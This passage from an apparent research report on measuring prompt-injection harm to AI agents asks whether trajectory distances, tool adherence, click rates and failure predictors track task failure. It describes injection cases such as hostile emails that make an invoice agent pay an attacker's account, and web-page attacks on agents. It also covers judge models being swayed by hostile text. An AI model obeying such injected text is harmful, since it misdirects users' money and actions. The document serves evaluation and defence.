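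The formula is not useful when applied to raw logs. A trajectory includes what the agent read, so every exposed run contains the hostile text and no benign run does, which makes the distance 1 even if the agent ignores the attack. Evaluators can delete the hostile text before comparing, provided that success depends only on what is left. But free-text logs are almost never identical, so two sets of benign runs would also have a measured distance of about 1. In practice, evaluators have to compare summaries of the trajectories.

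### What a summary leaves out

A small distance between summaries limits the harm only if the summary determines success. Two invented attacks on the invoice task show how the distance can misrepresent the harm. In the *route change*, the agent always pays through the portal when the mailbox is clean and always by bank transfer under attack, and the supplier accepts both. In the *payee change*, the agent makes the same five calls in every run, but under attack it always pays the attacker's account.

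| | Route change | Payee change |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, tool names only | 1 | 0 |
| Total variation distance, tool names and arguments | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate without the attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success rate under attack | 0.9 | 0 |

A distance based only on tool names is larger for the harmless attack than for the one that ruins every run. Including the tools' arguments reveals the payee change, but both attacks then have the maximum distance.

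A short calculation separates what behavioural comparisons measure from what they miss. Let g be a value of the summary, such as a sequence of tool names, with P(g) and Q(g) its probabilities in benign and adversarial runs. Let b(g) be the success rate of runs with that summary when there is no attack, and a(g) their success rate under attack. Then

fall in success = Σ [P(g) − Q(g)] b(g) + Σ Q(g) [b(g) − a(g)]

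The first sum is the effect of moving runs from one kind of behaviour to another. It is at most the distance between the summaries multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest b(g). In the route change, both routes succeed 90% of the time, so that gap is zero and the first sum is zero even when the distance is 1. The second sum is the effect of the *same* recorded behaviour succeeding less often under attack. In the payee change, it accounts for the whole fall of 0.9.

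A behavioural comparison estimates only P(g) − Q(g). The success rates b(g) and a(g) have to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the task works or a set of runs with known results.

Knowledge of the task is sometimes enough to show that the second sum is zero. This is the case if the payee, the amount and the number of payments determine whether the invoice is correctly paid, and the distance between summaries containing those three facts is then a valid limit on the harm. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right payee or the right amount, only that nothing else matters. Even if 60 benign runs and 60 adversarial runs all ended in the same single payment, sampling error would leave some room for harm, because the 95% confidence limit on the distance would be about 6 percentage points.

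The bound also fails if the attack changes what the same actions accomplish. Suppose the agent selects "pay saved supplier" after an attacker has altered the account number stored under the supplier's name. The agent's actions are the same as in a benign run, but the money goes elsewhere, so f is no longer the same function in both conditions. A task contract like those of Shahriyar and colleagues can exclude this from a test if it protects the stored account, but a live system offers no such guarantee. Delay can have a similar effect, for example when a detour makes an otherwise unchanged payment late and the summary does not include the time.

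### A bound built from single decisions

A related bound from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, starts from the agent's individual decisions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) studies the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's *policy* π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In the adversarial version, an attacker shows the agent a false state ŝ, but the environment still responds to the action from the true state s. An injected email is similar if it changes what the agent reads but not how the payment system works.

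Let V(s) be the total reward that the agent can expect from state s, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1. Let Ṽ(s) be the same quantity under the most damaging attacker, and R_max the largest possible reward in absolute value. Then

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × max_{s, ŝ} TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The last term is the largest change that any permitted false state can cause in the agent's action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues published a slightly smaller constant, 2R_max [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], because their proof builds on a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) but leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000 R_max instead of about 19,800 R_max.

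Both constants are so large that the bound is rarely informative. With γ = 0.99, no attack could reduce the expected total by more than 200 R_max. The bound is tighter than this limit only if the attacker can never shift the action probabilities by 0.01 or more.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the attacker changes only what the agent observes, follows a fixed rule that depends on the current state, and must choose the false state from a limited set. For a language-model agent, the state would have to include the whole history, since the agent can act on something it read ten steps earlier. A hostile tool that alters records violates the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues point to a different model, the *robust* Markov decision process, for attacks on the environment itself.

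They also give a three-state example with γ = 0.99. The best policy without an attacker earns 100 from every state, but an attacker who misreports the state can reduce that to 0. A policy that chooses actions at random acts the same whatever it sees, so the bound is zero and the policy earns 50 with or without the attacker.

A simpler version of the bound suits agents whose runs end in success or failure. Suppose the hostile text shifts the probabilities of the next action by a total variation distance of at most δ at each of N steps, and the tools respond to the same actions in the same way. At each step, benign and adversarial runs can then stay identical with probability at least 1 − δ, which gives

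fall in success ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ

With δ = 0.05, success can fall by at most 23 points over 5 steps, but by up to 99 points over 100 steps. Bounds used in language model training have a similar problem. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), classical bounds that grow with the square of the sequence length are vacuous for long tasks. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for language models that is tighter for long responses because it replaces the worst-case distance with an average over the tokens the model produces.

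Evaluators can also repeat the next-action comparison described earlier at every step of the benign runs, starting from exposure. The total variation distances, summed over the steps of each run and averaged over runs, give an upper limit on the fall in success. This limit is usually much lower than one that assumes the worst distance at every step.

Zhang and colleagues use their theorem for training, by penalising policies whose action probabilities change when the observation does. An upper bound suits this purpose because keeping the distance small keeps the possible loss small. An evaluator would need a *lower* bound to conclude from a large distance that the task was harmed. The route change shows that no general lower bound above zero exists.

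### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers have studied the same kind of inference for decades. In a clinical trial, the *true endpoint* is the result that matters, such as death from cancer, but it may be rare or take years to appear. Researchers therefore look for a *surrogate endpoint* that they can measure sooner, such as tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test for whether it affects the true endpoint. He argued that a strong correlation between the two endpoints is not enough.

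Later authors usually restate his criteria as four conditions, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* does:

- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true endpoint depends on the surrogate (the *prediction condition*).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment (the *capture condition*, after Prentice's word for it).

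Prentice added a restriction to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out in the average risk.

The capture condition is the hardest to meet. Prentice considered advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. Screened and unscreened women would need to have the same death rate, both among those with an advanced diagnosis and among those without one. The definition of "advanced" therefore has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers are rarely fatal, but strict enough that screening makes no difference to a woman's prospects after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the standard as very high and probably unrealistic.

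A treatment can also improve a surrogate closely associated with the true endpoint and still make the true endpoint worse, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias, but in follow-up trials it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

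Such a reversal can occur because the treatment has a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. It can also occur because the surrogate and the true endpoint have a common cause, so that changing one need not change the other. Randomly assigning the treatment does not solve this second problem because, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out, unmeasured factors can still influence both. Likewise, an evaluator can randomise which runs contain the attack, but not which runs are long. If hard invoices make runs both longer and more likely to fail, an attack that lengthens runs on easy invoices may do no damage.

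The following invented figures produce the paradox in an injection test that uses long runs as a warning sign:

| | Short runs | Success in short runs | Long runs | Success in long runs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80% | 95% | 20% | 50% | 86% |
| Adversarial | 95% | 70% | 5% | 50% | 69% |

Overall success falls to 69% under attack, even though the attack makes long runs rarer and long runs fail more often in both conditions. The attack leads the agent to skip the vendor check, which makes runs shorter and less reliable. An evaluator who applied the benign success rates to the adversarial mix of long and short runs would wrongly expect overall success to rise to 93%.

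### The criteria applied to agents

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes measures of an agent's process as surrogates in the medical sense. The condition-by-condition translation below goes further than that paper. It extrapolates from clinical trials and is not an established standard for injection tests. The attack corresponds to the treatment, the behavioural proxy to the surrogate, and the task outcome to the true endpoint.

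| Medical condition | Condition on a behavioural proxy | How it can fail in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment affects the true endpoint | The attack changes the success rate | The agent pays correctly despite the attack |
| Treatment affects the surrogate | The attack changes the measured behaviour | The proxy records tool names, and only the payee changes |
| Prediction condition | The measured behaviour is related to success | Both payment routes work equally well |
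| Capture condition | Runs with the same measured behaviour succeed equally often with and without the attack | The usual five calls now pay the attacker |
| No exact cancelling | Changes in behaviour do not offset one another in their effect on success | Some runs skip the vendor check and others recheck the account |

The capture condition implies that the second sum in the earlier formula is zero. Comparing trajectories can test only whether the attack changes the measured behaviour, not whether it changes the success rate, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The other conditions also concern success, so testing them requires known outcomes or a convincing account of how the task works.

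The experiment by Yan and colleagues shows how limited a test of prediction can be. Agents wrote tests for software bugs, and judge models scored the trajectories without seeing whether each test would later recognise the real fix. Predictions from the visible result and the cost alone had an accuracy of about 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the scores from the largest judge, which had 32 billion parameters, raised this to about 0.88. Four smaller judges gave no improvement distinguishable from zero. The experiment included no attacks, so it has no bearing on the capture condition.

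Even a proxy that meets Prentice's conditions for each attack may not show which attacks do damage. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves this for changes to software products, where teams want to replace live experiments with offline tests. In his counterexample, every change raises the surrogate by 1 or 2 units. For half of the changes, a higher surrogate improves the outcome by one unit overall, and for the other half it worsens the outcome by one unit. The capture condition holds for every change, but the effect on the surrogate gives no information about whether the outcome improves or worsens. Something similar would happen if some attacks added steps in which the agent verified the account, while others added steps in which it lost track of the invoice.

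Schultzberg also constructs the opposite case, in which the effect on the surrogate always equals the effect on the outcome, although the capture condition fails because the surrogate is a noisy measurement. Behavioural proxies are certainly noisy, but this case shows that noise alone does not rule them out. To compare attacks, an evaluator needs evidence that attacks with larger effects on behaviour also cause larger falls in success. Schultzberg calls the corresponding property *trial-level surrogacy*. Estimating it requires many attacks with known effects on both behaviour and success, because each attack provides only one data point.

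Effects on one metric may not predict effects on another, even when both are measured precisely. In Schultzberg's analysis of 183 headline experiments, a judge model's ratings and readers' clicks were both measured fairly precisely, but the effects on ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The judge rated how clearly a headline conveyed the article's content, not how much it would make people want to click.

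A judge model can also bias the result if its accuracy differs between the two conditions. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If the 90% falls to 87% in the treated group, a real improvement of 2.0 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error. This is a serious risk in an injection test, because a judge that reads the full adversarial trajectory also reads the hostile text, which may influence its verdict. Removing that text from the judge's input reduces the risk, although the agent's messages may still repeat it.

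The evidence for a surrogate is also tied to the treatments studied. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for human participants, concludes that nobody can verify a surrogate for a truly novel treatment, which is where a substitute for real experiments would be most useful. Evaluators face the same problem with new kinds of attack. If a proxy has correctly predicted the damage from emails that request a change of payee, relying on it for a reworded email of that kind is reasonable, but relying on it for an attack that works through the agent's stored memory would be much riskier.

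## Do runs that deviate fail more often?

An evaluator who knows that an attack has changed an agent's behaviour still needs to know how often each kind of behaviour leads to success. Ordinary benchmark runs can provide evidence because they record both the trajectory and the outcome. In most published comparisons, failed runs are longer and less orderly than successful ones. But agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often, so long runs would fail more often even if the extra steps did no harm.

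### Longer runs and harder tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counted the steps that three coding agents took on two versions of the SWE-bench benchmark. Failed runs were longer in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The gap was largest for the agent OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, where failed runs averaged 99 steps and successful ones 54. The failed runs also varied twice as much in length. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Success was associated with fewer tokens, shorter runs and lower tool entropy, meaning that the agent concentrated its calls on fewer tools.

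Task difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose simple invoices always take an agent 5 calls and it pays 95% of them correctly, while disputed invoices always take 15 calls and it pays 40% correctly. Over 100 invoices of each kind, the 135 successful runs average 8.0 calls and the 65 failed runs average 14.2. Failed runs are almost 80% longer on average, even though run length does not help predict failure among invoices of the same kind.

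*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested for this effect in 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents that each attempted the same 500 tasks once. It first pooled each agent's tasks, as earlier studies had done. For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. All 19 also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, as you would expect if difficulty caused both the longer runs and the failures.

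They then compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks on which some agents succeeded and others failed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

This second comparison has its own confounder because it holds the task fixed but varies the agent. An agent that habitually reruns the tests takes more steps on every task, and it may also be better at programming. One of the strongest agents spent 39.3% of its steps on validation. Neither the pooled result nor the reversal therefore shows whether extra steps help or hurt. The relevant comparison for an injection test is between runs of the same agent on the same task, which Mehtiyev and Assunção could not make because they had only one run per agent on each task.

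Mehtiyev and Assunção recommend looking at the structure of a run instead of its length. Across the 19 agents they studied, the solve rate rose with the number of steps an agent took before its first edit (a correlation of 0.68) and fell with the share of its first ten steps that it spent on edits (−0.78). But these correlations compare different agents, and a better model could both read more before editing and write better fixes. They also found that each agent's habits stay about the same whether the fix is small or large. That makes these habits useful for telling strong agents from weak ones, but it is not evidence that an agent is more likely to fail on the runs in which it edits early.

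Even for a single kind of work, the length of failed runs depends on the model. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that failed attempts in its tests on scientific software lasted an average of 48.5 minutes for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for a Haiku model. The Qwen model used up its budget on 37.3% of its attempts and the Haiku model on none. A rule that treats long runs as suspect would therefore work very differently for the two models. The paper also reports that 28.0% of model–task pairs had both a success and a failure in their first three attempts. These pairs let evaluators compare successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

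### The tools that successful runs share

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. Lee calls each pairing of a model and a task a unit. Of the 2,286 units with three runs, 515 (22.5%) had mixed outcomes, 286 always succeeded and 1,485 always failed.

For each task j, Lee defines a *consensus tool set* C_j, which contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. If T(τ) is the set of tools used in run τ, the run's *adherence* is

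A(τ, j) = |T(τ) ∩ C_j| / |T(τ) ∪ C_j|

Adherence is the Jaccard similarity from earlier, but it compares a run with what most successful runs have in common instead of with a single benign run. Suppose the consensus set for the October invoice is search, open invoice, check vendor, pay and confirm. The detour run, which opens a link in the hostile email and skips the vendor check, has an adherence of 4/6, or 0.67. The payee-swap run has an adherence of 1, even though it pays the wrong account.

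Lee built the consensus set for each model from successful runs by other model families, because including the model's own successes would have raised its score. This left 488 mixed units with enough data. Within these units, successful runs had higher adherence than failed runs by an average of 0.060 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to a 5.3-point difference in the chance of success. However, successful runs had the higher adherence in only 59.8% of units.

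Adjusting for run length reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.053. Leaving out tools whose names matched the task's subject, such as Notion tools in a Notion task, reduced it to 0.036. Picking the obvious application therefore explains only part of the gap.

An evaluator who can't observe outcomes can't build this consensus set, because doing so requires knowing which runs succeeded. The nearest substitute is the set of tools that most benign runs use, but if the agent usually fails the task, those are the tools it uses when it fails. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models which behave more consistently on repeats of a task also tend to be more accurate. But agents can also behave consistently when they fail. In Lee's data, adherence barely varied across the three runs in 25.4% of the units that always failed, compared with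 33.0% of those that always succeeded.

### When the gap appears

Lee also measured the gap at several points in the run:

| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | No |
| 25% | 0.011 | No |
| 50% | 0.012 | No |
| 75% | 0.015 | Barely (p = 0.043) |
| 100% | 0.039 | Yes |

The first tool call did not predict the outcome either. When a model started with a different tool than in its other runs, it succeeded 51.3% of the time. Lee concludes that agents drift from the consensus gradually, and that one departure makes another more likely. After a call to a tool outside the consensus set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with an overall rate of 18.1%.

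Failure itself could explain part of the late gap. Many tasks end with a call that writes a file or declares the work finished, and a run that gets stuck never reaches those calls, so its adherence is low because it failed. In Lee's worked example, the consensus set has three tools, which fetch some data, write a file and declare the task done. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, switched to a different fetching tool at step six and made 32 more calls outside the consensus. It ended without writing the file, which both lowered its adherence score and made it a failure.

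The failed run in that example left the usual path about 16% of the way through and never returned, which looks more like a single wrong turn than gradual drift. The example also shows why progress is hard to measure as a percentage of the run, since the successful run was over by step six.

The gap for complete runs is 0.039 in this analysis rather than 0.060, because Lee had to exclude runs with fewer than four tool calls and some units with too little data. This suggests that runs that stopped almost immediately contribute a fair amount to the 0.060 gap. Evaluators can easily spot such runs, since an agent that gives up after two calls stands out under almost any measure.

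The 22.7-point increase is also weaker evidence of compounding error than it seems. If an unusual but valid route needs four calls in a row to the same uncommon tool, all four count as departures from the consensus. Departures clustered in both failed and successful runs, and the clustering was only slightly stronger in failed runs (an increase of 24.7 points, compared with 20.7 in successful ones).

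### Does deviation cause the failure?

Lee describes deviation from the consensus as a *causal* mechanism of failure. Lee argues that the model and task are the same within each unit, so only random sampling can explain why one run succeeds and another fails. This comparison rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deviation, because the same random choices determine everything else that happens in the run.

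Suppose that in one of three runs the agent misreads the account number on the invoice. It can't find a matching vendor, so it makes two unusual searches and then pays the wrong account. The misreading caused both the deviation and the failure. Forcing the agent to use only its normal tools would prevent the searches, but the account number would still be wrong. Although sampling is random, nobody randomly assigned which runs would deviate.

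Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could raise both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to test whether adherence itself raises success. Researchers would branch each run three quarters of the way through, let one branch continue and push the other back towards the consensus tools. The paper's practical recommendation, to restart the least adherent third of runs at that point, depends on the result. Lee predicts that restarting would raise those runs' success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but did not restart any runs. The prediction comes from the same regression as the 5.3-point estimate, so it assumes the causal effect that the experiment would test.

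Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an experiment of a similar kind, using steps that look like mistakes instead of departures from a consensus. They applied the branching method described earlier to failed runs of a coding agent, restarting it many times from different steps. If h_t is the history up to step t, its *prefix value* V(h_t) is the share of continuations from that point that succeed. The loss at step t is then

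Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Over a whole failed run, the losses add up to the agent's starting success rate. A loss can be negative if the agent partly recovers.

In this way, the team analysed 47 failed runs of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, with an average of 331 continuations per run. Four judge models read the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. The chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps they marked (66%), and only 7 marks were on the step where it fell most. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged only 1 of 10, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the team tested.

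Many of these estimates are based on only 16 continuations on each side of the step, so small losses could have gone undetected. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about proxies that use a judge model to count wrong turns. Many steps look wrong but don't make the run more likely to fail, presumably because the agent usually recovers from them, and the step that does make the run fail may look unremarkable.

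Shen and colleagues also classify how each run failed. In a *cliff* failure, one step accounts for at least half of the total loss, while in an *erosion* failure the loss is spread over more steps. Both types occurred, and a proxy that detects one may miss the other.

### Predicting failure from the whole run

An adherence gap describes only one measure, while a trained predictor can combine many, including message lengths, error counts, repetition and the text itself. This makes the predictor a better test of how much information a trajectory contains about its outcome. Developers usually report the performance of such predictors as an *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives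 an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

Reported values for recent predictors range from 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a predictor can reach this range without seeing the run. In their example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each and succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second. The predictor assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

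The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful run is from the easy one, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task, so they tie. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

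In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

where A_within covers pairs from the same model and task, A_cross covers all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs from the same model and task. In the example w is 0.18, but in the benchmark data it never exceeded 0.00068. At that weight, replacing pure guesswork within tasks with perfect prediction would raise the pooled score by only 0.0003. The pooled score therefore contains almost no information about whether a predictor can distinguish a good run from a bad run of the same task.

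On 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. Pooled AUROC was also high on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where predictors of the same kind had a median of 0.855.

Within tasks, monitors that saw only the first few steps scored about 0.50 to 0.55. An evaluator of robustness is in a better position than a live monitor, because the run is over and the whole trajectory is available. The scores do improve as the run goes on, though not by much:

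| Data | What the predictor sees | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with three Llama 3 models | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The same | First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The same | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-bench tasks with two open models | Whole run | Not given | 0.656 |
| LiveClawBench with 17 models | Whole run | 0.726 | 0.587 |
| SWE-rebench with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Whole run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

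A predictor with a score of 0.656 would identify the failed run about two times in three when given one failed and one successful run by the same model on the same task. This is better than guessing, but it is a poor basis for judging a single run.

Fewer than half of the SWE-agent runs lasted 20 turns, so the rise in the first three rows could partly reflect which runs were still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked this by following only runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task score for these runs still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so later behaviour is more informative, at least up to the tenth turn.

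Stronger models' failures were harder to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. The weakest model scored 0.832 and the two strongest scored 0.444 and 0.490, which is no better than chance. The scores for individual models are very imprecise because the dataset has only 1,000 within-task pairs, or about 59 per model. But the same trend appeared among the Llama models, where the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. If this trend continues, a proxy calibrated on older agents will miss more failures in newer ones.

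These predictors learned from other tasks and then scored each run by itself. Comparing a run with other runs of the same task might work better, because it shows what is normal for that task. Lee's consensus set provides such a comparison, but successful runs had the higher adherence in about 60% of Lee's units, and the whole-run predictors ranked pairs correctly about as often. The two figures are not quite the same statistic, since Lee averaged the runs on each side, but both suggest a similarly weak link. In both cases, the link is visible mainly in the later part of a run.

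### Failures that show and failures that do not

The strength of the link between deviation and failure also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, compared many features of solved and failed runs. Failed runs tended to repeat commands more often, with a Cliff's delta of −0.36 to −0.48. *Cliff's delta* is the probability that a random solved run has the higher value minus the probability that a random failed run does. These deltas are equivalent to AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 for repetition alone. Time lost to running programs was less informative, with a delta of −0.16 to −0.30. But the comparison appears to pool challenges of different difficulty, and an agent has more reason to repeat itself on a hard one. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, run length had similar deltas when tasks were pooled, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.59 to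 0.78, but the relationship reversed when they held the task fixed.

The clearest evidence that different failures leave different traces comes from Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*. They studied 914 failed runs in which a coding agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 39.7% of these runs, the agent reached the correct code and then lost its own progress, which they call *Coherence Collapse*. It takes two forms:

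- In *confused thrashing* (29.1% of the 914), the agent edits the right file at least three times and none of those edits survives in its final answer.
- In *near-correct corruption* (10.6%), the agent writes something close to the reference solution and later overwrites or breaks it.

In five cases of near-correct corruption, the agent produced the exact reference solution and then broke it. All five intermediate versions passed the benchmark's tests when the team submitted them.

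Thrashing was more common in longer runs (correlation 0.34), but near-correct corruption was almost uncorrelated with run length (0.001). An evaluator who counts steps therefore has some chance of noticing thrashing but almost none of noticing near-correct corruption. In the invoice task, for example, the agent might fill in the payment form correctly, then change the correct amount to a wrong one and confirm. This adds only one call, the same number a careful agent would add by rechecking the amount.

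These figures describe only failed runs. Kim and colleagues do not report how often successful runs overwrite good work and then restore it, so the 39.7% can't be used to estimate how likely a run with repeated edits is to fail. Their classification also needs a reference solution, and an evaluator who can't check outcomes won't have one.

We would learn even less from comparing where agents worked. With two of the three harnesses the team tested, the five most capable models edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that agents changed all the right files in 59–81% of failed runs. Most of these failures came from the code the agent wrote, and a list of the files it opened would look much the same as in a successful run.

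Untidy behaviour is also common in runs that succeed. About half of the successful phone runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded in GraceBench contained a deviation or a loop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of "Lucky Passes", in which coding agents reach a passing answer through brittle trial and error. A behavioural proxy may well flag those runs, even though an outcome check counts them as successes.

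Runs that deviate fail somewhat more often, even when the model and task are the same. The effect is small for broad measures such as tool sets, and a proxy's usefulness depends on whether it detects the kind of failure that occurs.

### Deviation caused by an attacker

Using figures from ordinary runs to convert a behavioural difference into an estimate of harm is valid only if a deviation caused by an attacker affects success in the same way as a spontaneous one. This is a version of the capture condition for surrogate endpoints. Under that assumption, an attack that lowers an agent's average adherence by 0.12 would reduce success by about 10.6 points, based on Lee's estimate of 5.3 points per 0.060.

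The conversion can overestimate or underestimate harm. In ordinary runs, an agent often deviates because it is already confused, and that confusion, rather than the deviation, may cause the failure. An attacker can send an agent that understands the task to an irrelevant page. If the agent then goes back and pays the supplier, the conversion has overestimated the harm. But attackers can also choose the most damaging deviation. An agent that isn't under attack will very rarely replace the supplier's account number with a stranger's, so ordinary runs contain almost no information about what happens when it does. That attack leaves adherence unchanged, so the conversion would estimate zero harm.

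Randomly choosing which runs contain the attack does not make the conversion valid, because it does not randomise how the agent behaves afterwards. The attacked runs that deviate may still be the ones in which the agent was struggling before it read the hostile text.

Ordinary runs are least informative about the tasks on which attacks are easiest to study. Comparing runs within a unit requires both successes and failures, so Lee's estimate applies only to the 22.5% of units with mixed outcomes. An evaluator testing for disruption would prefer tasks that the agent reliably completes, because any failure under attack then stands out. On those tasks, ordinary runs contain no failures to compare with the successes, so they can show that certain deviations are harmless when the agent makes them by itself, but not which deviations would make it fail.

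## When attacks change behaviour, does the task fail?

Ordinary runs provide little evidence about deviations that somebody else causes. Experiments that deliberately change an agent's input and record both its actions and whether it completed the task provide better evidence. Success usually falls in these experiments, but the size of the behavioural change poorly predicts the size of the drop. In the form-filling experiments described earlier, for example, attacks cut success by 23.6 points but raised the average number of actions by at most 9%.

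### A large fall in success with few clicks

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as web agents on simulated versions of nine websites, including GitHub, Slack and Walmart. Programs checked the final state of each site, so the results don't depend on a judge model. Agents attempted the same tasks without an attack, with attacks picked at random, and with attacks that the ANGLER system had refined using the results of earlier runs. Each attacker had 100 runs per model on each site.

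Average task success was 61.9% without an attack. It fell by 15.5 points to 46.4% with the random attacks, and by 17.5 points to 44.4% with ANGLER's. These falls are too large to be run-to-run variation, since three repeats of the whole ANGLER evaluation on one model gave success rates of 51.9%, 49.7% and 52.9%.

The behavioural measure is whether the agent clicked the link or button that the attacker had added to a page.

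| Model | Clicked the attacker's link | Success without attack | Success under ANGLER | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 62.2% | 28.9% | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1% | 59.7% | 46.8% | 12.9 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.5% | 73.2% | 58.0% | 15.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 50.1% | 41.2% | 28.9% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 47.4% | 43.6% | 27.7% | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 41.1% | 67.3% | 51.9% | 15.4 |
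| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 69.8% | 52.3% | 17.5 |

Across the eight models, the correlation between the click rate and the fall in success is only 0.24, and that depends entirely on GPT-4o. Without GPT-4o, the correlation is −0.81, so success fell slightly more for models that clicked less. An evaluator who had only the click rates would have concluded that the attacks barely affected GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

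Part of the explanation is that the click rate leaves out one of the five attack types. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker adds text to the user's own instruction, so there is no link to click. Direct injections reached the attacker's goal in 32.5% of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs, while attacks placed on web pages did so in 0.5% at most. Since the overall rate was 9.7%, about 30% of the model's runs must have been direct injections. For these runs to account for the whole 17.3-point fall, their success rate would have had to drop by about 58 points, to roughly 20%.

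An agent that receives two conflicting requests may refuse both and so fail the task. Page attacks may also have caused failures without being clicked, for instance when a pop-up covered the page and the agent spent steps getting past it. Huang and colleagues report task success only for all attack types combined, so either explanation could hold. Direct injections are also a questionable test of disruption, since changing the user's request arguably changes the task.

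Task failure also rose less than attack success. ANGLER's refinements increased the attack success rate from 15.2% to 20.4% but lowered task success by only another 2 points. On two of the eight models, task success was higher against ANGLER than against the random attacks.

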